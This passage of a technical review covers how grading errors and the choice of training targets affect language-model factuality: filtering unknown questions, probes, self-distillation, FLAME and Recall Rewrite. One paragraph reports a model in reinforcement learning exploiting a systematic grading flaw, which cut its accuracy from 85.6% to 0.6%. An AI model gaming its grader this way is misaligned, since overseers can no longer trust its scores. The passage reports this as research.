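The resampling method of Becker and colleagues avoids this problem by taking its claims from human-written responses, so the agreement only has to show whether the model knows them. A claim counts as known if at least two of its five questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one. The method relies on the human-written responses being correct, because the model may share their errors.

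### Probes on hidden states

A probe reads the model's internal activations instead of its answers. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) feeds each claim to the model separately and takes the activations $h$ at the claim's last token in a middle layer. A logistic regression then estimates the probability that the claim is true:

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the probe's output matches labelled examples. The labels came from MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model that compared claims about 151 to 250 separate subjects with reference documents. Once trained, the probe needs no documents. The paper then compares probes with document checks for filtering training data.

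In principle, a probe can catch a confident falsehood, as the one in *Inside-Out* did with the Volvo bus. But a probe needs access to the model's activations, and it can learn the mistakes of the grader that produced its labels. The paper trained a new probe for every combination of model, subject area and type of text. One probe, for Llama-2 and claims from Wikipedia biographies, labelled every claim false.

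### Why selection magnifies grading errors

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, and the grader accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 sampled answers, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. The grader accepts 47.5 of each on average, so half of the accepted answers are wrong.

In general, let $p$ be the success rate, $a$ the share of right answers the grader accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. A sampled answer is right and accepted with probability $ap$, and wrong and accepted with probability $f(1-p)$. The share of wrong answers among those accepted is therefore

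$$W = \frac{f(1-p)}{ap + f(1-p)}$$

The table applies the formula to this example and to the acceptance rates of two judges described above.

| Success rate | Example (95%, 5%) | Legal judge (85%, 3.2%) | Mathematics judge (83.8%, 33.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 42% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 13% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 4% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 4% |

The share of accepted answers that are wrong is highest for questions with low success rates, and if the model never gives the right answer, every accepted answer is wrong. Accepting fewer wrong answers lowers this share far more than accepting more right ones. In the example, at a success rate of 0.05, raising the fraction of right answers accepted ($a$) from 95% to 100% lowers the wrong share only from 50% to 49%, while cutting the fraction of wrong answers accepted ($f$) from 5% to 1% lowers it to 17%.

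More sampling doesn't solve the problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that an accepted answer chosen at random has at most a $1 - W$ chance of being right, however many answers the model produces. Extra samples also bring more hard questions into the dataset. If $f$ = 5% and errors are independent, a question the model never gets right has a 40% chance of getting at least one answer accepted in ten samples. With 160 samples, the number SliCK uses, the chance is 15% even if $f$ is only 0.1%.

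Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, tested this effect on mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B produced up to eight solutions per problem, and a program accepted those whose final answer matched the reference. Three mathematics PhDs then checked 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups of problems. The share they judged wrong rose as the formula predicts, from 28% where the first two attempts had included both an accepted and a rejected solution, to 35% where the first accepted solution came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% where it came between the fifth and the eighth. Two judge models checked larger samples and marked no more than about 24% wrong in any group. Some of the solutions judged wrong had the right final answer but flawed reasoning, so the error rates for short factual answers may be much lower.

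The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B on preference pairs from such samples. Drawing 16 solutions per problem instead of two tripled the number of pairs, but average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 21.7% to 20.7%. Rao and colleagues blame lucky guesses, but they also argue that learning from rare solutions requires larger changes to the model. Grading errors may therefore not be the only cause.

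Strict rules are more vulnerable to wrongly rejected answers. If all ten answers must pass and the grader independently rejects 5% of correct answers, a question the model always gets right fails 40% of the time. But if the ten answers are identical and the grader is consistent, they all get the same verdict, and only about 5% of such questions fail.

Whether errors are random or systematic also matters during training. Gupta and Joshi mostly cover reinforcement learning, where the model trains repeatedly on the grader's verdicts. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the verdicts reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another experiment, a systematic grading flaw that the model could learn to exploit cut the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.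 A model has less opportunity to find such flaws when it trains on a dataset built once from fixed samples, but several rounds of sampling and training would increase that opportunity.

### Reducing the damage

One defence is to keep an answer only if two graders accept it. If both have the rates in the example and their errors are independent, they jointly accept 90% of right answers and 0.25% of wrong ones. At a success rate of 0.05, the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 50% to 5%. But graders tend to make the same mistakes. If the second grader accepts half of the wrong answers that the first accepted, the share falls only to 34%.

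Iyengar measured this overlap with eight judge models and found that at least six of them accepted a third of the wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one call raised the share of wrong answers accepted on MATH-500 from 50.7% to 53.4%, but cut it by a quarter on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models together provided only about as much information as two independent ones. The errors of different kinds of graders, such as string matching and a judge model, may overlap less, although both will accept a falsehood that appears in the reference answer.

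Dataset builders can also drop answers on which graders disagree. Gupta and Joshi report that such answers were mostly wrong in one study, which supports leaving them out of the training targets. *VeriTaS* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark, combines verdicts from several models and filters them by agreement, and its labels came close to those of human annotators. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) applies a similar approach to existing fact-checking benchmarks, correcting mislabelled examples and moving ambiguous ones into a separate set. If the grader outputs probabilities, dataset builders can keep high-scoring claims and discard those near the cut-off. This leaves less training data and won't remove the grader's confident errors.

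Checking a sample by hand gives estimates of $a$ and $f$, which can correct the measured success rates. If a fraction $r$ of answers passes, then $r = ap + f(1-p)$, so

$$p = \frac{r-f}{a-f}$$

With the legal judge's rates, a pass rate of 0.60 corresponds to a success rate of 0.69. The correction works best for averages over many questions, because a particular question's reference answer may cause the same error every time.

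The sample has to include plenty of wrong answers. If a person checks 100 of them and finds that the grader accepted none, $f$ could still be as high as 3%. At a success rate of 0.05, with $a$ = 95%, more than a third of the accepted answers would then be wrong. The check also needs repeating when the model changes. On one coding benchmark, Iyengar found that the standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

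## Which questions should a supervised dataset keep?

A dataset builder who has estimated a success rate for each question can use it to decide which questions to train on. Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on different mixtures of questions from their four SliCK categories, which range from HighlyKnown to Unknown. The training target was always the reference answer.

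### Varying the share of unknown questions

Every training set contained 6,142 questions of the same 12 types, such as where a person was born or which music label represents an artist. Only the share of Unknown questions varied. The 10,481 test questions were of the same types but shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so training couldn't supply the answer to a test question. Any difference in test accuracy had to come from how well the model used facts it had learned before fine-tuning.

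Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy at two points in training. The first was early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on a separate set of development questions peaks. This happened after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training set). The second, which they call convergence, was after 50 epochs, when the model answered every training question correctly.

A higher share of Unknown questions lowered test accuracy at early stopping and lowered it much more at convergence. But in a dataset of fixed size, more Unknown questions also means fewer known ones. To separate the two effects, the models were trained again on each set with its Unknown questions deleted. At early stopping this made almost no difference, so the Unknown questions had been harmless. At convergence the reduced sets gave much better accuracy than the full ones.

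The difference arises because the model learns known questions faster than Unknown ones. At early stopping, it had learned the answers to most of the known questions but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. A plausible reason is that known questions mostly require the same adjustment, recalling a stored fact and stating it in the right format, while each Unknown question requires the model to learn a new association.

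A linear regression summarises the effect. If $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown training questions that the model has learned to answer, and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset, then

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

with accuracy in percent. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$). In a dataset that is half known and half Unknown, learning all the known answers adds 3.65 points, and learning all the Unknown ones then subtracts 4.15. The measured accuracy for this mixture fell by 4.2 points between early stopping and convergence, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

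The deletion test is better evidence than the regression that the Unknown questions caused the fall in accuracy. Models trained only on known questions lost very little accuracy between early stopping and convergence. The regression alone can't separate the effect of the Unknown questions from the effect of longer training, because a model that trains for longer also learns more of them.

The harm also extended to seven question types that were absent from training, where the coefficients were +3.2 and −3.0. Learning unknown answers to "Where is X located?" can therefore make a model worse at answering "Who founded Y?"

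Early stopping doesn't require sorting the questions, but Gekhman and colleagues point out that it may work less well when a dataset covers many tasks with different best stopping points. Deleting the unknown questions protects against overtraining in that case too.

### Are the surest questions the best ones?

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether training only on HighlyKnown questions is the safest choice if unknown questions are harmful. They compared training sets drawn from a single category with the natural mix of all four. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

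| Training questions | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | MaybeKnown test questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 60.1 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 69.9 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 59.2 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 52.9 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 67.6 | 95.5 |

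Training on MaybeKnown questions, which the model answers correctly with some prompts but not others, worked better than training on HighlyKnown ones. About four fifths of the 3.1-point lead came from MaybeKnown test questions. A likely reason is that a HighlyKnown answer already has a probability near 1, so its loss is close to zero and the model learns little from it. On a MaybeKnown question, a wrong answer holds some of the probability. Training shifts that probability to the right answer, and the improvement carries over to similar questions outside the training set.

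The natural mix did as well as the MaybeKnown set at early stopping, so a dataset needs some MaybeKnown questions but doesn't have to consist entirely of them. With longer training, the natural mix lost 1.7 points, while the MaybeKnown set lost 0.4.

Dropping unknown questions therefore helps, but keeping only the ones the model answers most reliably does not. A rule that requires all ten sampled answers to be correct rejects about 90% of questions with a success rate of 0.8, which are probably among the most useful. A rule that requires only one correct answer in 160 includes the WeaklyKnown questions, which lowered accuracy when the model trained on them alone for 50 epochs. The experiments compared categories rather than cut-offs, so they don't identify the best threshold between these extremes for counting a question as known.

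### Learning to guess or losing stored facts?

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training on unknown questions teaches the model to answer without the knowledge to support its answers. The harm to unrelated question types fits this explanation. But they also leave open the possibility that a model gets a familiar question wrong because training damaged its memory of the fact.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the explanations. They first reproduced the effect by training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions. Accuracy on other HighlyKnown questions peaked at 93% in the first two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the answers to the Unknown questions. When they trained the model only on the HighlyKnown questions, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

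They then compared three explanations:

- **Guessing:** the model learns to answer whether or not it knows.
- **Limited capacity:** new facts take up space and push out old ones.
- **Interference:** learning a new fact alters stored facts about similar things.

To test these explanations, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely, but learning a million realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million codes lowered it by only about 4. The form of the name should make little difference if the model were only learning to guess or running out of space.

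Names that were part realistic and part code had intermediate effects. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the two kinds of mixed name, and 10.3 for realistic names. The drop was larger for the kinds of name whose internal representations in the model were closer to those of real cities before fine-tuning.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory, in which the network links a vector $k$ for each place to a vector $u$ for its country. Suppose it takes one training step on a new place $j$ in country $a$. For an existing place $h$, the score of any country $y$ then changes by

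$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average country vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The angle brackets are inner products, which are large when two vectors point in similar directions. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes Milan towards Greece too, because the two names have similar vectors. A random code has much less overlap with Milan, so it barely affects it. The model predicts which new facts do more damage, but not how much damage they do.

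These results are strong evidence against the capacity explanation but weaker evidence against guessing. A random code is easy to tell apart from an ordinary place name, so a habit of guessing that spread mainly to similar names could produce the same pattern.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a mechanism that could fit either explanation. They invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and taught the model some of these facts so that they counted as known. Fine-tuning the model on unknown facts then reduced its attention to the person's name, so the name had less influence on the answer. The larger this decline, the more errors the model made. *PRISM* (2026) summarises a related 2024 finding by Ghosal and colleagues, that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can suppress information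 specific to the subject and lead to generic but plausible answers. A model that names a plausible university without using the person's name is in effect guessing, even if it still stores the correct university.

Dang and colleagues replaced all the training facts of one type, such as universities, with unknown ones and kept known facts for the other three types. Accuracy on the affected type fell by more than half after three epochs, and accuracy on the other types fell too. Even a few unknown facts were very harmful if the training set contained no known facts of the same type. Someone who can't remove every unknown question should check that each question type still includes known ones. Adding a small amount of known data late in training also reduced the errors.

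### New facts in a LoRA adapter

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. To test whether this protects stored facts, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 facts it did not know, then asked it about 21,036 facts in total.

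Learning only ten new facts damaged the model. The number of distinct answers it gave fell by more than half, and it gave one answer, the French town of Alençon, 9,393 times. It also declined no questions, while the original model had declined about 15% of them.

Known facts had a similar effect, so this isn't direct evidence that unknown facts teach guessing. After training on a single unknown fact, the model still declined 758 questions. When the training set also included ten HighlyKnown facts, it declined none. Training only on answers can therefore remove refusals even if the model already knows most of those answers, so filtering out unknown questions won't preserve refusals.

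Pletenev and colleagues recommend mixing known facts with new ones, but their results are uneven. When they trained a model on 3,000 new facts, 23.5% of the facts in the test moved to a lower knowledge category. Adding ten HighlyKnown facts for each new one reduced this to 14.9%, but the model then learned only 48% of the new facts instead of 98%. With 500 new facts and the same addition, the model still learned 97% of them, but the share of facts that moved to a lower category rose from 19.5% to 21.3%. The known facts may therefore have helped in the larger experiment mainly by slowing the learning of new ones. All these models trained for ten epochs, and the researchers did not test early stopping.

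### Can a different training method replace filtering?

Another option is to keep the unknown questions and limit any damage that learning new facts does to what the model already knows. Kaplan and colleagues do this with self-distillation, which trains a model to keep its predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself.

1. Train the model on HighlyKnown questions for one epoch, so that it learns the answer format.
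2. Freeze a copy.
3. Continue training on both HighlyKnown and Unknown questions, with a penalty for departing from the copy's predictions.

In simplified form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the copy's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The first column of figures shows accuracy on HighlyKnown questions outside the training set.

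| Training method | Existing facts retained | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| LoRA, best setting | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Training the attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| HighlyKnown questions only | 95.8% | None in training |

Penalising changes to the model's weights instead of its predictions helped much less. The predictions for likely answers were the ones that mattered. In a test with invented places, applying the penalty to only the 76 likeliest tokens at each step worked about as well as applying it to all tokens, while applying it to 76 random tokens did not help.

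Self-distillation is clearly better for teaching the model new facts, since filtering removes those facts. For only making the model use its existing knowledge more reliably, filtering still gave the best results on well-known facts. Its lead was 5 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2 to 3 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first step also uses questions that someone has already sorted.

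The comparison changes for facts the model knows less well. Accuracy on MaybeKnown questions fell from 64% to 43% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to about 58% after self-distillation and 60% after training on HighlyKnown questions alone. On WeaklyKnown questions, the HighlyKnown set did worst, with accuracy falling from roughly 16% to below 5%, compared with about 14% after ordinary fine-tuning. This is further evidence that training only on HighlyKnown questions narrows what the model can recall.

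Self-distillation may be most useful when sorting is impractical. Kaplan and colleagues also applied it to 15,000 unsorted examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. Accuracy on existing facts ended at 85.2%, compared with 79.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, and response quality did not suffer. However, the test used only 229 factual questions. It also did not include a filtered version of Alpaca, so it does not show whether self-distillation can match filtering on such data.

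Training only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, is a simpler alternative that worked well in the small model. In the two larger models, training the full attention layers did not prevent forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one component of those layers.

### How much can prompting recover?

Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, compared training only on known questions with training only on unknown ones. With early stopping, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.3% on EntityQuestions after training on known questions and 28.3% after training on unknown ones. At convergence, the gap grew from 12.1 to 13.7 points. Early stopping had made Unknown questions harmless for PaLM 2-S when the dataset also contained known ones. These results suggest that early stopping can't make up for a lack of known questions.

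The researchers then added worked examples from the known training data to the test prompts, in some cases with reasoning steps. The model trained on unknown questions rose to 41.6% and the other to 43.5%, so the early-stopping gap shrank to 1.9 points. Most of the missing answers were therefore still in the model, but fine-tuning had made them harder to retrieve with a direct question. So "forgetting" in the interference explanation can't mean that these facts were erased, since a few examples could bring them back.

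The true gap may be somewhat larger, because Gong and colleagues reported the set of prompts that worked best for the model trained on unknown questions. The method hardly changed the gap on biographies, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, it widened the gap from 2.6 to 12.8 points. Simply rewording the questions lowered accuracy and left a large gap.

Suitable examples in the prompt can make up for a poor choice of training questions, but only if the user supplies them. They can also hide the effect of that choice during testing, so Gong and colleagues warn against comparing data selection methods only with prompts that contain worked examples. Tests of a selection rule should also include questions in the form that users will ask them.

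### Adding questions in stages

Success rates change as a model trains, so a question that was unsuitable at first may become useful later. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore trained in two stages. They first trained only on MaybeKnown questions, then remeasured the model's knowledge of all of the roughly 169,000 training questions. In the second stage, they used the questions that were now MaybeKnown, plus a random 20% of those now HighlyKnown to prevent forgetting.

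| Model | Before training | After one stage | After two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 29.93% | 32.98% | 33.80% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 31.55% | 39.16% | 39.59% |

The first stage produced most of the improvement. The second stage added 0.8 and 0.4 points, and differences between training runs could account for some of that. Further rounds did not help Qwen2-7B. Each extra stage also requires generating many new answers to every question.

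Some of the apparent learning between stages was measurement noise. After the first stage of training Qwen2-7B, about 6,800 questions moved from the two lower categories to MaybeKnown, but about 5,300 made the same move by chance when Li and colleagues tested an untrained model twice. The evidence for larger changes is much better, because about 3,600 questions moved from the two lower categories to HighlyKnown after training and none did in the repeated test. All of these questions were outside the first training set, so training on partly known facts can make other stored facts easier to recall.

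The experiment also shows that filtering doesn't remove the need for early stopping. Over 25 epochs of training on MaybeKnown questions, Qwen2-7B peaked at 33.0% and ended at 30.5%. PaLM 2-S had lost much less from long training on the same category.

### Which findings hold for newer models?

The main result has held up well. Learning unknown facts also reduced accuracy on known ones in Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, and Dang and colleagues confirmed their key results on Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-32B. Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims in open-ended instruction data and found a similar effect in Qwen 3 4B. Kaplan and colleagues also found that all three of their models learned the answer format first and lost old facts later, which is the pattern that motivates early stopping.

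The advantage of MaybeKnown questions has less support. Li and colleagues chose these questions because of the PaLM 2-S results and did not compare them with the other categories. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only on HighlyKnown questions suppresses weakly known facts, but they did not train on MaybeKnown questions.

It is also unclear how well this applies to the largest models. Gong and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but their "unknown" questions were familiar ones with stray symbols inserted into the names. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models have stored most of the facts they fail to recall. For such models, a filter that drops every unknown question may discard facts that training could make easier to recall.

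## Should the target be a reference text or the model's own?

For a short question that the model can answer, it hardly matters whether the target comes from a reference text or the model. The choice matters more for longer texts, such as biographies. One written by a person may contain facts the model doesn't know, and one written by the model may contain falsehoods. Filtering can reduce either problem, so a dataset builder has four options: human-written or model-written text, each with or without filtering.

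| Target | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Reference text | Includes true claims that the model doesn't know |
| Unfiltered model answer | Includes false claims |
| Model answer with unsupported claims removed | Limited to what the model happened to write |
| Reference text with unknown claims removed | Loses true claims, and needs a good test of what the model knows |

### FLAME, the 2024 comparison

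Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) began *Flame* with a small experiment in which Llama-2 7B wrote biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. The documents made the biographies much more accurate, raising their FActScore from 39.1% to 55.4%. But after fine-tuning on the document-based biographies, the model scored only 35.7% on new people, slightly below the 37.9% it scored after fine-tuning on those written from memory. The test covered only 183 people, so the 2.2-point gap could be chance.

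The main experiment used Llama-2 70B and 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. The base model answered each instruction ten times, with five similar instructions and their human answers in the prompt as examples. The researchers compared three sets of training targets: the human answers, the model's answers, and a mixture that used the model's answers only for instructions that call for facts. Training on the mixture is the supervised half of their method, FLAME, and the other half uses preference pairs.

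| Training targets | FActScore on biographies | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Win rate on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples in the prompt) | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 | Not reported |
| Human answers | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 50.0% |
| Model's answers | 48.5% | 19.6 | 20.6 | 48.1% |
| FLAME mixture | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 | 51.2% |

The win rate is how often a judge model preferred a model's answers to those of the model trained on human answers. Compared with that model, the one trained on the FLAME mixture made 7.3 fewer wrong claims and 1.2 fewer correct ones per biography. On 141 other fact-heavy instructions, its FActScore was no better (54.2% against 54.4%).

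Sorting the instructions helped. When Lin and colleagues skipped this step and drew equally on human and model answers for every instruction, the win rate fell to 47.6% and the FActScore to 48.4%.

No fine-tuned version matched the untuned model's accuracy, but training on the model's own answers did less damage than training on human answers. The human answers led the model to write much more, about 48 claims per biography instead of 29, and most of the additional claims were wrong.

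### What do unfiltered answers teach?

Training a model on its own unfiltered answers should do little to improve its accuracy. The ten sampled answers to the Toledo District question, right and wrong, name the towns in roughly the proportions that the model already produces, so training on all of them would correct almost nothing.

More exactly, the gradient of the loss sets the direction in which training changes the parameters. Averaged over the model's own samples, this gradient is zero (the minus sign in the loss makes no difference):

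$$\sum_y P_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y P_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so no change to the parameters can alter their sum.

This holds for the first training step, with samples drawn at temperature 1 from the same prompt that training uses. Real experiments depart from those conditions. Lin and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt when sampling but not when training, so the model learned to write in the same format without them. Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes training favour the model's most likely claims, including confident mistakes such as attributing the Volvo B58 bus to BMW. Repeated passes over a small dataset can also entrench any errors in the samples. These effects favour true claims over false ones only to the extent that the model's more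 likely claims tend to be true.

### Filtering the model's own text

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* adds that missing signal by removing claims before training. The researchers tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B on biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. For the biographies, they used 7,207 people for training and 932 others for testing.

1. The model writes ten texts about each person at temperature 0.7. The opening of the person's Wikipedia article serves as the reference text.
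2. A language model splits every text into atomic claims.
3. A filter removes claims. The external filter keeps a claim if MiniCheck finds support for it in the full Wikipedia article. The internal filter keeps it if a probe on the model's hidden states predicts that it is true.
4. A program cuts all versions of a training example to the same number of claims.
5. Llama 3 8B merges the remaining claims into a paragraph. If none remain, the target is a refusal.

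Step 4 is there because the internal filter rejects more claims, and text length affects factuality. The program finds the version with the fewest accepted claims and trims the others to match, keeping the claims that their filter scored highest. For unfiltered reference text, it keeps the claims that come first. The researchers also trained on the same number of claims picked at random from the model's own text, to see how much of the benefit came from length alone. These are the results for Mistral on biographies:

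| Training target | Factuality | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Reference text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Reference text, internal filter | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Own text, random selection | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own text, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own text, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Even random selection raised factuality by 24 points, so about half of the total improvement came with shorter answers and more refusals. The other 23 points came from choosing which claims to keep.

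Without a filter, the model's own text was no better here than the reference text, though randomly selected claims from it beat the reference text in six of the nine combinations of model and subject. With the external filter, the model's own text beat the reference text in all nine, by 4 to 33 points. The internal filter added another 0.1 to 7.9 points. It also helped when applied to reference text, by 6 to 30 points, except for Llama-2 on biographies, where the faulty probe left nothing to train on.

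The gap between training on reference text and training on the model's own text may come partly from the training schedule. There was only one reference text per person, and the researchers trained on these texts for ten times as many steps. Experiments by Gekhman and colleagues showed that longer training makes unknown facts more harmful. The comparisons between filters on the model's own text don't have this problem.

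The internal filter's advantage is surprising, because it let more unsupported claims into the training data. The Wikipedia articles supported only 85.6% of the claims it kept for Mistral's biographies, compared with 100% by definition for the external filter. Some of the unsupported claims may still be true, since MiniCheck makes mistakes and articles leave things out.

Part of the explanation is that the claims only the probe accepted were shorter and vaguer. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, the probe alone accepted "Raumer was born in Germany", while the document check alone accepted the title of one of his major works. Training on vague claims teaches a model to make statements that are easy to get right, and these count as much as specific ones in the factuality score. Two people rated the detail of 100 biographies from the resulting Mistral model on a scale from 0 to 2. The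 average was 0.95, and one biography that scored 0 consisted only of the sentence "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence."

For short answers, the external filter did slightly better than the internal one, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. Mistral answered 68.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly before fine-tuning. Training it on unfiltered reference answers, which included answers the model couldn't give on its own, cut this to 44.2%. Training Mistral on its own answers gave 72.9% with the external filter and 71.0% with the internal one.

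The benefit also carried over to other subjects. After training on its own plot summaries with the internal filter, Mistral scored 68.6% on biographies, so it had learned something more general than facts about the people in a dataset. However, it also refused 44.5% of the requests.

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a similar method with a way to control how cautious the model becomes. The base model writes five answers to each prompt, and a larger model, Llama3-405B, finds the errors using reference material. The dataset builder then chooses which of the five to correct and use as the target. More of the answer remains after correction if it was accurate to begin with, so the model learns to write fuller answers when trained on the most accurate one and to stop sooner when trained on a less accurate one. At the cautious setting, Llama3-70B reached 87% correctness on average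 across biographies, mathematics, medicine and coding, compared with 51% after training on reference answers, but its answers contained only 25% of the content needed for a complete response.

### Filtering the reference text instead

Human answers have advantages that a base model's answers may lack, such as a clear structure and a sensible choice of detail. Removing only the claims the model doesn't know from the human answers would keep most of these advantages.

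Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, started with long human answers full of specialised facts. GPT-4o split each answer into claims. The researchers then measured Llama-3.1-8B's uncertainty about each claim from the probabilities it gave to the claim's words. They discarded the most uncertain quarter of the claims, and GPT-4o joined the rest into new answers.

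Training on more of the original answers made the model less truthful. Its score on biographies fell from 56.5% with a tenth of the data to 50.2% with all of it. When the uncertain claims were removed, more data made the model more truthful, but a judge model instructed to ignore truthfulness rated it less helpful.

The uncertainty measure predicts fairly weakly whether a claim is true. When Wu and colleagues used it to separate the models' true claims from false ones, the best cut-off was only about 62% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the filter is meant to find claims outside the model's knowledge, and many of those are true.

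Becker and colleagues replaced this measure with their five-question test of recall. They call the full method Recall Rewrite.

1. GPT-5-mini splits the reference answer into claims and separates those that require knowledge from those that rest on the prompt, opinion or general reasoning. It also lists knowledge that the answer needs but doesn't state, such as the form of a haiku.
2. It writes the five questions for each claim that requires knowledge, and the base model answers each one twice, at temperature 0.5.
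3. GPT-5-mini marks each of the ten answers as supporting the claim, contradicting it or unrelated. A known claim needs support on at least two questions and contradiction on at most two.
4. GPT-5-mini rewrites the reference answer without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it writes a refusal.

Both conditions in step 3 allow for badly written questions. The rule requires more than one supported question because a question may give the answer away. It permits a few contradictions because a question may be so vague that several answers are valid.

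The rule is stricter when fewer answers are unrelated to the claim. If none are unrelated, a claim passes only if at least three questions get two supporting answers each. Assuming the answers are independent, a claim the model gets right 70% of the time then passes about 48% of the time, and one it gets right 90% of the time passes about 95% of the time. If all the non-supporting answers are unrelated, two supporting answers out of ten can be enough.

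One reference answer gave dark matter's share of the matter in the universe as about 85%. All ten of Qwen 3 4B's answers contained 27% instead, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The rewritten answer keeps the explanation of dark matter and leaves out the percentage.

### The 2026 comparison

Becker and colleagues compared this method with three others on 3,468 Open Assistant prompts, using the base version of Qwen 3 4B. Two were FLAME's supervised stage and Wu and colleagues' method, UNIT-cut. The third, Evidence Rewrite, starts from the model's own text. The base model writes an answer and expands it into a longer draft, a fact-checking pipeline checks the claims against Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini writes a new answer from the supported claims.

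The test questions covered 500 people, plus 500 entities from WildHalu, a benchmark in which about half the entities have no Wikipedia page. The table shows the percentage of claims that were supported, excluding refusals. The number of wrong claims was calculated from the published percentages and counts.

| Training target | WildHalu, supported | Biographies, supported | Biographies, correct claims | Biographies, wrong claims |
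|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| Own text, unfiltered (FLAME) | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 | about 9,800 |
| Own text, fact-checked (Evidence Rewrite) | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 | about 5,000 |
| Reference text, uncertain claims removed (UNIT-cut) | 81.2% | 45.1% | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Reference text, unrecalled claims removed (Recall Rewrite) | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

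FLAME did worse than ordinary reference text on both tests. Evidence Rewrite did better, partly because of the longer draft. Without it, the supported share on biographies was 37.8%, still above FLAME's, and the number of correct claims fell to 2,453.

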